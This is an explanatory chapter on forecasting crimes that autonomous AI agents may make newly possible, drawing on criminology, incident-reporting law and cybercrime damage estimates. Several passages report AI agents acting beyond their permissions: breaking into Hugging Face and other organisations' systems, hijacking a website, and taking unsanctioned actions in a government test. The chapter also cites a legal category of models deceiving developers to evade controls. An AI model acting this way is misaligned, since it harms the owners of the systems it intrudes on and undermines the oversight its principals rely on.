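# Forecasting which crimes autonomous AI agents will make newly possible

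## AI agents and how criminologists explain crime

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools over many steps, with little human direction. People use agents to write software, answer customers and buy things online, and they can also use them to commit crimes. Many of these are old crimes, such as fraud, that agents make easier to commit or more common. Others may be new, in that nobody could commit them until software could act for people. Forecasting the new ones takes some knowledge of how agents work and a theory of why crimes happen. Criminologists had a useful theory decades before agents existed.

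### What an agent is

A chatbot produces text for a person to use, whereas an AI agent can also act on its own output. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, describes this work as a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome and starts again. An agent asked to book a flight might search for fares, pick one, find that the seat has gone, try the next and pay. A program around the AI model, called the harness, keeps the loop running and executes the model's commands. The agent's action space consists of its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. This affects which crimes an agent could commit, since an agent with a web browser can find a fare but also needs a payment card to spend someone's money.

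Some agents pause for approval at every turn, and others decide and execute alone. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, covers systems between these extremes, which can do most of a task independently but still need their principal for the critical decisions. The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. A delegated action is a step that the agent carries out for a principal who did not choose or see it, and a long task can contain hundreds of them. Organisations are often vague about what they have delegated. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) argue in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* that developers bury decisions about an agent's authority and oversight in prompts, tool definitions and runtime policies, although these decisions are requirements for the whole system.

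Developers have built agents for research, software engineering, customer service and the control of robots, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). One agent it describes, Manus, searches the web, writes software and makes purchases. The report also cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months, or slightly more than triples each year. By late 2026 the strongest agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But programming suits agents because a computer can check the result immediately. The software figures don't show how well the same agent would run a fraud, where the other party may get suspicious and hang up.

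Suppose a man wants to send fake invoices to a thousand small firms. With ordinary office software, he has to find the names, write the invoices, send them and answer the doubtful replies himself. He could hire an assistant to do this, but the assistant might work out what the invoices are and demand a bigger share or go to the police. An AI agent could do the same work without another person having to know about the plan. The agent may refuse, since developers train their models to turn down such requests, and the company that runs it may notice, but these safeguards are not quite the same as an employee's conscience and fear of prison.

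It is debatable how much the need to hire people limits offenders. The legal principle of the "innocent agent" protects someone who unknowingly carries out part of another person's crime, so an offender could in theory split a job among helpers who each see a harmless piece. A commenter replying to *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the principle doesn't protect helpers who deliberately ignore obvious signs, and that an offender could rarely get much crime done this way without some helpers catching on. This argument rests on common sense rather than data, but if it is right, an offender who replaces hired people with software removes a real obstacle.

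### Routine activity theory

Routine activity theory, which the sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979, holds that a crime needs a likely offender and a suitable target to meet where no capable guardian is present. Most other explanations of crime look for what made someone an offender.

A burglar passing a house with a portable television in the front room on a weekday morning will probably keep walking if someone is at home or a retired neighbour is pottering about next door. If everyone in the street has gone to work, he may go in, even though his character and his need for money are the same. *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998) defines a guardian as anybody whose presence would discourage the crime. Guardians are seldom police officers, and most have no idea that they are guarding anything. The paper describes a target's attraction by its value,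 inertia (mostly its weight), visibility and ease of access.

Cohen and Felson used this to explain why crime in the United States rose after the Second World War, a period of growing affluence. More women went out to paid work, so more houses stood empty during the day, and plastics and transistors meant those houses held more valuables that one person could carry. Felson and Clarke even claim that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate in the 1960s and 1970s is the weight of the smallest television on sale that year. This claim calls for some caution, because televisions got lighter over the same years in which houses emptied, and a single trend line cannot separate the two. Under either explanation, crime can increase without any increase in the number of offenders.

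Cohen and Felson had left out the people who restrain the offender and those who look after the place. Felson added the handler in 1986. A handler is someone who knows the likely offender well enough to influence him, typically a parent, and this influence works only where someone can recognise him. In *Those Who Discourage Crime*, Felson says that big cities and cars help young people escape it. In 1994 the criminologist John Eck added the place manager, who runs the setting, such as a doorman, bus driver or bar owner. Textbooks now call handlers, place managers and guardians "controllers", and DocMcKee's *Section 4.1*, a chapter on crime science, lists probation officers among the handlers and private security among the guardians. In the house example, a burglar has to get away from a mother who wants to know where he is going, get past the caretaker if the home is in a managed block, and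 find nobody in.

Felson also ranks controllers by how much responsibility they feel: owners and family first, then employees assigned to watch, then other employees, and last passers-by. The architect Oscar Newman and the writer Jane Jacobs trusted in many eyes on the street, but the researcher Pat Mayhew found that when too many people are around, each leaves the watching to the others. Felson sides with Mayhew about passers-by. The ranking is useful for thinking about agents because a forecaster has to ask who is supposed to watch a transaction between two pieces of software, and whether anyone feels responsible for it.

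### Why the theory suits forecasting

Motive is very hard to forecast. Felson and Clarke argue that researchers who study why individuals turn to crime run into statistics that "seem to go in circles", whereas those who study settings tend to reach agreement. Routine activity theory takes the supply of willing people as given, so a forecaster can ask which targets are newly within reach and which controllers are now absent. Forecasters can answer these questions about a technology while it is still spreading.

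Some evidence supports the assumption that willing offenders exist. Felson and Clarke cite American experiments from the 1920s in which researchers gave schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about the cheating and steal coins. Only a few children resisted every temptation. Petty dishonesty in a classroom is very different from extortion, but the result suggests that more people could become offenders than actually do, and that easy opportunities draw people in.

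The Covid lockdowns were something like a natural test of the theory, because daily routines changed within weeks. Police in Scotland recorded 18% fewer offences in April 2020 than in April 2019, and shoplifting fell by nearly half. Fraud rose by 38%, and in May it was 72% higher than a year earlier. In *Reterritorialising the policing of cybercrime in the post-COVID-19 era*, Horgan, Collier and colleagues attribute these changes to opportunities for crime moving from the street to the home and online. They also mention boredom and anxiety about lost jobs as possible causes. Both concern motive rather than opportunity, so the test is not clean. Still, a forecaster who considered only where people and their money would be that spring would have correctly predicted the direction of change in both shoplifting and fraud.

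Miró-Llinares and Moneva (2020), in *Environmental Criminology and cybercrime*, accept that theories of this kind are weaker as explanations because they neglect the offender, but the same narrowness makes them precise enough to use for prevention. Criminologists also dispute whether a theory about people and things meeting in time and space applies to the internet at all. The theory identifies crimes that could happen but doesn't predict how many people, if any, will commit them, so the forecaster has to get that number from another source.

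### Crimes with, against and by AI

Criminologists usually classify crimes involving AI by the role the AI plays. Hayward and Maas distinguish crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI in *Inteligência Artificial e Crime* (2026), the Portuguese translation of their 2021 article.

In a crime with AI, the offender uses AI as a tool. In March 2019, criminals used a clone of a chief executive's voice to telephone the head of a British energy subsidiary, who transferred $243,000 to them. Lawal and Jones, in *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, report newer examples, including fraudsters using multilingual chatbots to deceive several romance-scam victims at once.

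In a crime against AI, the AI system is the target. Researchers have shown that stickers on road signs and road surfaces can make a self-driving car ignore a speed limit or swerve into oncoming traffic, but these were demonstrations, not actual crimes.

Crimes by AI are the odd category. In 2015 a group of artists in Switzerland ran a program that bought one item at random each week on the dark web, the hidden part of the internet where illegal markets operate. It bought fake designer jeans, a set of master keys and ten ecstasy pills. Police in St. Gallen seized the computer, and the authorities brought charges against the artists and, formally, the program. Three months later they dropped the charges and returned everything except the ecstasy. The program was hardly an agent by the definition above, since it planned nothing. Agents that broke into outside computers in 2026 without being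 told to fit the category much better.

*The New Actor* (2025) similarly divides AI's roles into tool, target and possible offender, so the scheme has held up reasonably well. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, thinks it still treats AI too much as a tool. He argues that most of the literature puts a human at the centre of every crime as organiser and beneficiary, and that criminologists ought to study AI agents as social actors that interact with one another. His terms are useful even to readers who don't fully accept that argument. He calls an agent's behaviour deviant when it departs from expected norms, unlawful when it breaks a rule of any kind, and criminal only when it falls under criminal law. Two pricing agents that quietly push up prices may be deviant without being unlawful or criminal. Forecasters of crime need to predict behaviour that is criminal in this sense,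 or state clearly that they are predicting something else.

The more important gap here is that the three-way division sorts crimes by the AI's role and doesn't distinguish new crimes from old ones. The cloned voice was used for an old trick, the urgent call from the boss, and a fraud that an agent commits without orders might be just as old. The division does little more than help a forecaster avoid overlooking a whole class of candidate crimes.

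### The crime harvest

The usual argument for forecasting crime comes from the British criminologist Ken Pease, who in 2001 described the "crime harvest", the wave of crime that follows a product released without thought for its misuse. His example was the mobile phone. Manufacturers designed it to be small, light and desirable, which also made it ideal to steal. Offenders also learned to "clone" phones to make calls without paying the phone company. Security came later, and as late as 2009, according to the Design Council's *Design out crime*, three teams of British designers and technologists spent six months on a competition to make phones "crime proof".

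Designers usually pay little attention to crime, offenders exploit the product, and someone adds a partial remedy after millions of people already have it. This pattern is much older than electronics. *Crime fighters*, an article in the trade magazine The Engineer, traces it back to the Penny Black, the first British postage stamp. The ink that cancelled it was soluble in water, so Victorians washed it off and reused the stamp. The Post Office soon replaced it with the Penny Red and a permanent black ink.

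In *Future Imperfect*, Ekblom argues that reacting after a crime harvest is the worst option, spotting the first signs and raising the alarm is better, and anticipating the harvest is best. His framework for doing this extends routine activity theory. He also grants that false alarms cost money, which enthusiasts for foresight tend to overlook. The argument also relies on selected examples. Phones and stamps come to mind because they had harvests, while products that criminals ignored get little attention. The harvests show that good forecasts would have been valuable, but not that anyone could have made them.

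Felson and Clarke offer a rough way to predict when a product will attract thieves. A product passes through innovation, growth, mass market and saturation, and thieves are most interested in the two middle stages, when many people want the product and not everyone has it. In 1998 they expected laptop theft to fall once laptops were as ordinary as pocket calculators. But they noted that cars, after most of a century, showed little sign of reaching saturation, so the model gives the order of the stages but not their dates. It also covers only theft of the product itself. People might steal AI agents, but they might also use them to steal, and in that case a cheap agent in every household could make theft worse.

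### How this differs from predictive policing

Police forces already forecast crime, but only familiar kinds. Berk's *Artificial Intelligence, Predictive Policing, and Risk Assessment for Law Enforcement* describes predictive policing as forecasting crimes in time and space, such as which streets will see burglaries and when. Analysts have years of records to work from and can check a forecast within weeks. The manual for police analysts that includes the POP Center's *Step 60* lists typical questions, such as whether recent victims will become victims again and whether today's hot spots will stay hot. It describes past behaviour as perhaps the best predictor of future behaviour, though an imperfect one.

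Forecasts of overall crime rates also rely on the past. Ekblom describes a British model that predicted property and violent crime from the economic cycle, and notes that such models give very general answers and fail when offenders find an unprecedented opportunity. He has in mind cases like the burglars who discovered, within weeks of a council handing out wheeled rubbish bins, that they could use the bins to climb garden walls and hide stolen goods.

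Forecasters have no records of crimes that have not happened yet. Pease once remarked that there were no car thefts on record in the 1850s. A model trained on that decade's police files would have predicted no car thefts each year, and it would have been correct until people started to own cars.

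## Writing a forecast that events can settle

Events cannot settle the forecast "AI agents will enable new crimes". If no such crime has come to light by 2030, the forecaster can claim that it is still coming or that it happened unnoticed. If one does come to light, a sceptic can call it ordinary fraud with better software. Forecasters avoid this argument by writing resolution criteria, rules fixed in advance for what would make a forecast true or false. These criteria also let other people grade the forecaster later, usually with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't).

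### What to count

A forecaster can count criminal acts, reported incidents, prosecutions or money lost. Most people care about the acts, but nobody sees all of them. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a review for the research organisation GovAI, cites an estimate by Britain's National Crime Agency that victims report only about 14% of cases. Reported incidents are easier to count, but their number also rises when victims become more willing to come forward.

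Prosecutions leave the best records, but they come late and depend on whether the police take an interest. When a Swiss artists' program bought ecstasy on the dark web, the authorities dropped the case. A 2014 forecast that a program would buy illegal drugs by itself would have come true within about a year, but a forecast of a conviction would have failed. Money lost is the hardest of the four to measure, as the damage estimates below show.

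The forecaster also has to decide what counts as one incident. In July 2026, agents in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute took 19 unsanctioned actions (acts outside what their principal had permitted) in 10 of 122 runs. That could be counted as 19 incidents, 10 or one. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) defines an incident as one documented departure from a specified rule by one agent or one coordinated set of agents, so 700 agents that attack a company together can make up a single incident. For a crime nobody has yet seen, forecasters can avoid most of this problem by asking whether it will happen at least once.

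### Acts that no law forbids yet

Campedelli's distinction between deviant, unlawful and criminal behaviour is useful for harms that the law doesn't yet address. Campedelli classes an agent's systematic breaches of privacy rules as unlawful, and fraud and breaking into computer systems as criminal. If a forecast counts only criminal acts, whoever judges it can look the answer up in a statute. But legislators are less likely to have anticipated crimes that agents make newly possible, so this rule tends to exclude the cases the forecaster is looking for.

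Participants in a 2020 workshop at University College London also counted harmful acts that were not yet illegal. This covers more acts, but someone has to decide how much harm is enough to count, and sensible people may disagree.

A forecaster would probably do better to ask separately whether agents will carry out a described act, whatever its legal status, and whether a named legislature will make that act a crime by a given date. He can then see whether he misjudged the technology or the politics. Campedelli also thinks that patterns of deviant behaviour can reveal weaknesses before the behaviour grows into crime, so forecasts of such behaviour may be worth making as early warnings, as long as nobody includes them in a count of crimes.

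Acts that would clearly be crimes if a person committed them raise a different problem when an agent commits them without a person's order. Lemieux and Abouzeid call the agents in the 2026 incidents deviant rather than criminal because "crime" implies intent and culpability, which they think the systems lack. On that view, the forecast "an agent will commit theft" could never come true if read strictly.

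California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, offers a way round this problem. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, includes a clause covering cyberattacks and unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". A forecaster can use the same wording for any offence. The forecast should also name a jurisdiction and specify the date of the law it applies, since an act can be a crime in one country and not in another, and a legislature can change the law during the forecast period.

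### How much the agent did by itself

The word "autonomous" in a forecast can cause a lot of disputes. For example, in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), the transcript of a hearing that California legislators held in August 2026, Kyla Guru of the AI developer Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the company's model to spy on about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. This case fulfils a forecast that AI will do most of the work in a real attack, but not a forecast that an agent will attack without a person in charge.

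SB 53 applies to conduct with "no meaningful human oversight", which leaves a judge to decide what "meaningful" means. Lemieux and Abouzeid grade autonomy along several dimensions instead of assuming it. This is more accurate, but a yes-or-no question still needs a cut-off. One solution is to list the decisions that no person made, such as choosing the victim and writing or approving the messages. A judge can check these delegated actions against the agent's logs or an offender's confession.

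Often there will be no logs. Nick Gleason of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the same hearing that a developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot see what people do with their copies. An offender who runs such a model on his own computer may be the only person who knows how much of the fraud the model carried out.

### Who judges, and by what date

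The forecaster should name the documents that count as evidence and someone else to settle unclear cases. The question also needs a deadline for the event and a later one for the evidence, because agent incidents can stay hidden for months. In September 2026 Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, described a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May. Anyone who had closed a question about such attacks at the end of June, with no allowance for late evidence, would have missed it. Deliberate concealment can last much longer. Lukosiute and colleagues mention Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that in some cases kept its access to networks for up to five years before anyone discovered it.

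### One forecast rewritten

Suppose someone predicts that "AI agents will soon be stealing money by themselves". The table replaces the sentence piece by piece.

| Vague words | Replacement | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| "AI agents" | An AI system that planned and carried out the fraud over many steps, using tools | Whether a cloned voice or a chatbot's script counts |
| "stealing money" | Obtained at least £10,000 by deception from real victims, in conduct that would be a crime in England and Wales, under the law on 1 January 2027, if a person had done it | Whether software can have criminal intent, and whose law applies |
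| "by themselves" | No person chose the victims, or wrote or approved the messages to them | How much human help is too much |
| "will be" | At least one case, described in a court document, a police publication or a report by the model's developer | Whether a rumour or an unexplained loss is enough |
| "soon" | The fraud took place in 2027 or 2028, and the document was public by the end of 2029 | Whether the forecaster can keep waiting |

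The finished question is whether at least one AI agent will obtain £10,000 or more in this way during 2027 or 2028, according to such a document made public by the end of 2029. This is much clumsier than the original question, and its rules will sometimes give a silly result. For example, a case that most people would count might not qualify because the fraudster looked over the list of victims and crossed one out. The £10,000 threshold is also arbitrary, but some minimum is needed to exclude pranks and trivial sums.

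More importantly, the forecast is now about a documented theft. An agent could rob hundreds of people in 2027, and the answer would still be "no" if nobody worked out that an agent had done it. The probability of a "yes" is therefore lower than the probability of the crime, and a careful forecaster gives both probabilities.

### What AI companies disclose

AI companies hold the most detailed records of what agents do, and mostly decide for themselves what to publish. Guru told the hearing that Anthropic had searched 141,000 of its test logs after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The search found three cases in which Anthropic's models had got into the systems of real organisations. Lemieux and Abouzeid, writing later in the year, count four. A company that never searched its logs would have had nothing to disclose and would have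 looked safer, so Lemieux and Abouzeid describe their record as selected by disclosure and don't use it to estimate how often agents misbehave.

Disclosures can therefore settle whether something has happened at least once, but not reliably whether it has become more common, since a rise in disclosures may only mean that more companies have started looking.

### Reporting duties in California and the European Union

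Legislators have tried to make disclosure compulsory. Under SB 53, the developer of a "frontier model", one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The definition has four parts:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm;
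- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Nearly all crime falls outside this reporting duty. If agents stole $1,000 from each of a million people in separate frauds, the thefts would total $1 billion, but probably not in a single incident. The duty also doesn't apply to agents built on smaller models. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois have copied the definition word for word. They argue that it gets the order wrong, because a company often needs an investigation to learn whether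 a model deceived anyone or whether the risk has grown, even though the purpose of a report is to start that investigation.

In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that it had not met the threshold. He also said the state had learned of the summer's incidents only because the companies chose to publish them. A spokesperson for his office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company.

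The public can't read the individual reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must produce an anonymised summary each year. A forecaster could easily write a question about the number of incidents in that summary, but that number would be a bad measure of crime, because the state could correctly record none in a year when agents had broken into several companies.

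The definition may also change before a forecast falls due. Officials must recommend each year whether to update the meaning of "frontier model". OpenAI itself wants a stronger law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, lists better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to secure. A question that uses the legal term should quote the current definition, so that a later amendment doesn't change the question.

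The European Union's AI Act has a wider definition of harm but covers fewer systems. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, as the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, a law firm's summary of the draft, lists death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The list has no 50-person minimum. But the Act defines high-risk systems mainly by their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, so a general-purpose agent used for fraud would usually not qualify. Developers of the largest general-purpose models have a separate duty to report.

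The Commission gave August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. This source will probably contain very little before then. Judges may also struggle with the wording, since the law firm DLA Piper (2025) found many of the terms in the definition vague or undefined.

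### Police figures

Police forces count crimes against ordinary people, which the AI laws mostly leave out. The City of London Police, who lead on fraud in the United Kingdom, received 956 reports in 2025–26 in which victims identified AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before. Reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, or from about £6,200 to about £10,000 per report.

The figures rose fivefold in a year, but they depend on what victims notice. A victim may recognise a fake video of a celebrity once someone points it out, but he has no way of knowing whether a person or an agent wrote the friendly messages that followed. News coverage of AI fraud may also lead more people to mention AI. The police describe cloned voices, manipulated images, fake websites and chatbots used in existing types of fraud, but these descriptions don't show whether an agent ran any of the frauds.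 A forecaster could use the series to settle a question about AI in fraud but not one about agents.

The amounts are also small compared with other fraud. Investment fraud alone cost victims £879.8 million in 2025, according to the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025*, so the losses that victims linked to AI were equal to about 1% of that. Reports of investment fraud rose by 31% over the year, but the police say an increase in fraud wasn't the only reason. In December 2025 a new national reporting service, Report Fraud, also replaced Action Fraud, so a forecaster can't tell how much of the next rise comes from the new system.

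Official assessments that combine many sources tend to state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. The British government's National Assessment Centre (2026) judged it "likely" that the fraud threat had increased between 2023 and 2025. If government analysts are unsure whether fraud rose in past years, a forecast that it will rise by a fifth needs to be checked against a better measure than their assessment.

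### Estimates of total damage

Many forecasts about AI and crime give a percentage, such as "agents will raise the cost of cybercrime by 20%". To settle one, a judge needs to know what cybercrime costs now. Lukosiute and colleagues found that 27 estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year.

Some of the largest estimates of the cost of cybercrime come from security companies, which sell protection and gain publicity from frightening numbers. One of them, eSentire, put the cost at $9.5 trillion for 2024 without publishing a method. Other estimates don't measure losses. The research organisation RAND published three models in 2018, one of which treated every asset as vulnerable, even cornfields. The highest total was $22.5 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that this would be about 22% of world output, and that RAND was modelling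 how much value was exposed to attack, not how much attackers took.

Estimates based on crime reports depend heavily on how much crime goes unreported. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024. If victims report one dollar in ten, and the rest of the world loses money in proportion to its income, global losses were 16.6 × 10 × 3.8 (the ratio of world to US income), or about $630 billion. If they report nine dollars in ten, global losses were about $70 billion.

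Lukosiute and colleagues prefer surveys that ask a random sample of people or firms what they have lost. In a British government survey, 43% of businesses had suffered a breach or attack in the past year, 16% of those had come to some harm, and the worst incident cost the harmed firms £8,260 on average. That averages about $726 per British business. To estimate global losses, they multiply this by three to account for incidents the survey didn't cover, then by the number of British firms, and then scale the result up to include the public sector and other countries, which gives about $200 billion. They call the factor of three a subjective judgement, and without it the estimate would be two thirds lower.

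Adding individuals' losses and spending on defence brings the estimate to about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The table shows how different baselines change a forecast.

| Baseline | Annual damage | What a 20% rise adds | Rise needed to add $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukosiute and colleagues, low end | $100 billion | $20 billion | 100% |
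| Lukosiute and colleagues, central | $500 billion | $100 billion | 20% |
| Lukosiute and colleagues, high end | $1 trillion | $200 billion | 10% |
| eSentire | $9.5 trillion | $1.9 trillion | about 1% |
| RAND, highest model | $22.5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | about 0.4% |

Two people who both forecast a 20% rise may therefore disagree by a factor of more than 200 about how much money criminals will take. A judge also could not detect the rise, because 20% growth in damage would move the plausible range from $100 billion–$1 trillion to $120 billion–$1.2 trillion, and the two ranges overlap almost completely. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that nobody can directly detect a gradual AI-caused increase in data this poor.

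A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by predicting the change in one named series, such as the losses reported to the FBI, because the errors will partly cancel if they stay the same from year to year. But they may not. The head of the FBI's complaint centre estimated that only 10 to 12% of American victims had complained to it in 2016. A move from 10% to 12% would raise complaints by 20% even if the number of crimes stayed the same. The mix of crimes also changes. Six types of crime made up 30% of the FBI's complaints from individuals in 2019 but only 14% in 2024. And even if the series showed a real rise, a forecaster couldn't tell from it how much was due to agents. Thomas McClellan of the security company Palo Alto Networks told the California hearing that it would be very difficult to identify which attacks came from a frontier model.

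Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching narrower signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software, talk of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in whom fraud gangs hire. They propose that a standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists periodically judge whether the combined evidence shows, say, a 20% increase in a particular crime. Forecasters could then predict the panel's verdict, which might be wrong but would come on a known date.

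## Telling an old crime made cheaper from a new opportunity

Forecasters have to treat old crimes that agents make cheaper differently from new ones that agents make possible. An amplified crime is an existing crime that agents make cheaper, faster, easier or more common, while the kinds of offender, target and protection stay the same. Police have records of these crimes, so forecasters can start from past numbers and estimate how fast they will rise. A new opportunity is a combination of offender, target and missing protection that did not exist until agents could act for people, so there are no past records of it. Many cases are hard to classify. Criminologists had a similar argument about the internet and never quite settled it, but one of them proposed a test that forecasters can adapt.

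### The dispute over internet crime

In a 2001 article, Peter Grabosky of the Australian Institute of Criminology argued that most computer crime was familiar crime in a new medium, or "old wine in new bottles". For example, a dishonest share promoter on the internet still lies about what the shares are worth. *Criminalidad virtual* (Grabosky, 2019), the Spanish translation of the article, lists the motives of computer criminals as greed, lust, power, revenge, adventure and the wish to taste forbidden fruit. Grabosky thought that none of these motives was new, but that they had become easier to act on.

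Grabosky thought routine activity theory explained online crime as well as street crime. He granted that opportunities for crime were multiplying and that distance made policing harder. For example, if an Australian fell for an investment fraud run from Albania, the authorities in both countries might well have more urgent priorities. He expected people to rely first on protecting themselves, as they had two thousand years earlier.

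The criminologist Majid Yar replied that the internet breaks the theory's assumption that offender and target meet in one place at one time (*The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'*, 2005, reprinted in *Crime and Deviance in Cyberspace*). Distance and the family's working hours matter to a burglar, but online no site is nearer than another and people come and go at all hours. De Paoli (2018), in *The engineer-criminologist and "the novelty of cybercrime"*, mentions another of Yar's points, that information has no bulk, so weight doesn't protect a file from thieves as it protects a wardrobe. Yar also called the internet a "force multiplier", because one person with few resources can reach thousands. He still thought criminologists could adapt most of the theory's concepts, and he gave only "qualified support" to the idea that cybercrime is a new form of crime.

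Miró-Llinares and Moneva answer that offender and target do meet online, but in "cyber places" such as inboxes and forums, and not necessarily at the same moment. A phishing victim has to open the email, just as a thief has to be where the object is. The sender may have logged off hours before, because the message stays in the inbox. On this view the internet makes meetings more likely, and cyber places differ in how open they are and who is watching, much as streets do. An inbox that an agent reads for its owner would be a cyber place too, though the owner might never open it.

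Leukfeldt and Yar (2016) later tested the theory in *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*. They examined whether the value of what people had, their visibility, their accessibility and their guardianship affected how often they fell victim to six cybercrimes, using a sample of 9,161 people. Visibility clearly played a role. Accessibility and personal guardianship gave mixed results, and value and technical guardianship had almost no effect.

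This is weak evidence for either side. The finding on value looks odd, since burglars generally care what is in the house. It may be that much internet crime went to everyone at once, so criminals had no reason to pick out people with more to lose. If so, value may start to matter again once agents can cheaply study each victim. But other studies found different results, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability in Cybercrimes* (2022) describes the field's findings as inconsistent.

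### Wall's elimination test

Wall, in *What are Cybercrimes?*, a short article from the winter of 2004–05, proposed to sort internet crimes by imagining that the internet was gone. He called this an "elimination test", and it produces three groups:

- Traditional crimes, in which offenders use the internet to talk to each other or look things up. Without it, they switch to another means of communication and carry on.
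- Hybrid crimes, which are traditional crimes with new global opportunities, such as worldwide frauds. Without the internet they continue, but less often and in fewer countries.
- True cybercrimes, which exist only because of the internet and vanish with it. Wall's examples include spam, phishing and theft of intellectual property.

Some of the examples are doubtful, since people were copying music onto cassettes long before they could download it. Wall's reason for the test is sounder. He argued that existing laws tend to cover traditional and hybrid crimes, so the legal problems they raise are mostly about procedure, whereas there may be no law or police experience to fall back on for true cybercrimes. *Maintaining order in virtual communities* (Jacques, 2007) reports that Wall and his colleague Matthew Williams later renamed the test the "transformation test" and kept the same three groups.

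Officials prefer a simpler split, which a 2013 report for the British Home Office made popular. *Reconsidering Crime and Technology* (Lusthaus, 2024) quotes the report's definitions. Cyber-dependent crimes, such as hacking, spreading viruses and flooding a website with traffic until it fails, require computers or networks. Cyber-enabled crimes, such as fraud and theft, are traditional crimes that computers increase in scale or reach. The split has no separate category for an increase so large that it changes the crime, which is often the difficult case with agents.

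Computer timesharing, which predates the public internet, created one of the clearest examples of a new opportunity for crime. In the early 1960s a large computer typically sat in a closed room, where a technician ran the programs that programmers handed in, often on punched cards. Controlling who entered the room was therefore enough to protect the machine. Timesharing let many people use one computer at once from terminals, some of them in other organisations. De Paoli studied 22 documents that engineers wrote about timesharing between 1965 and 1975, and he argues that they faced a completely new kind of rule-breaking, unauthorised access by a "malicious user" of the system. This offence required a shared computer, because the offender used his own terminal to get at other people's data. Locking the computer room could not prevent it.

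Legislators were much slower than the engineers. De Paoli notes that such behaviour became a crime only decades later, citing the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 as an example. The engineers' foresight is mildly encouraging for forecasters, because they recognised the missing protection from the design of the system. But De Paoli chose a worry that turned out to be justified, so his study can't show how many other worries were unfounded.

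### Adapting the test to agents

Wall's test doesn't work well on agents as it stands. The internet carried messages between people, whereas an agent does work that people used to do. Without the agent, the offender can usually do the work himself or find someone else to do it, so the test would classify nearly every crime as old. It is more useful to replace the agent with something else and ask what remains of the crime. Wall did not propose this adaptation, which originates in this reference, and nobody has tried it on a large set of cases.

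There are three replacements, and each of them lacks something that an agent has.

| Replacement | What it can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A simple script | Repeat fixed steps cheaply, at any hour, without telling anyone | Judgement when something unexpected happens |
| One human accomplice | Improvise, persuade and answer questions | Time for more than a few victims at once |
| A thousand hired workers | Improvise with many victims at once | Low cost and secrecy |

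A fraudster could use a script to send fake invoices to a thousand small firms in minutes and collect from any that pay without checking, so this part of the fraud never needed an agent. He would lose the firms that write back with a question, because the script couldn't answer them. An accomplice could, but at thirty firms a week he would need about eight months to get through the list, and some firms would probably have called the police by then.

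A thousand workers could run the whole fraud at full speed, but the man might lose money. If one firm in fifty pays $2,000, he takes in $40,000, and if each worker costs him $100, he spends $100,000. He also has to trust all of them. Even if each worker has only a 0.5% chance of informing on him, the chance that none of them does is less than 1%.

The invoice fraud is still recognisable after every replacement, so agents amplify an existing crime. The same is true of the fraud that used the chief executive's cloned voice, because a skilled mimic could have made the call. The script also rules out some very modern-sounding crimes as new opportunities. For example, the Swiss artists' program bought things at random on the dark web, which did not require an agent's judgement.

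The thousand workers also have some basis in reality. Lusthaus mentions the "fraud factories" of Southeast Asia, which appear to rely on human trafficking for staff. Gangs that force people to work have found a horrible partial solution to the problems of wages and loyalty. An agent that runs the same scams therefore amplifies a crime that already exists on a large scale.

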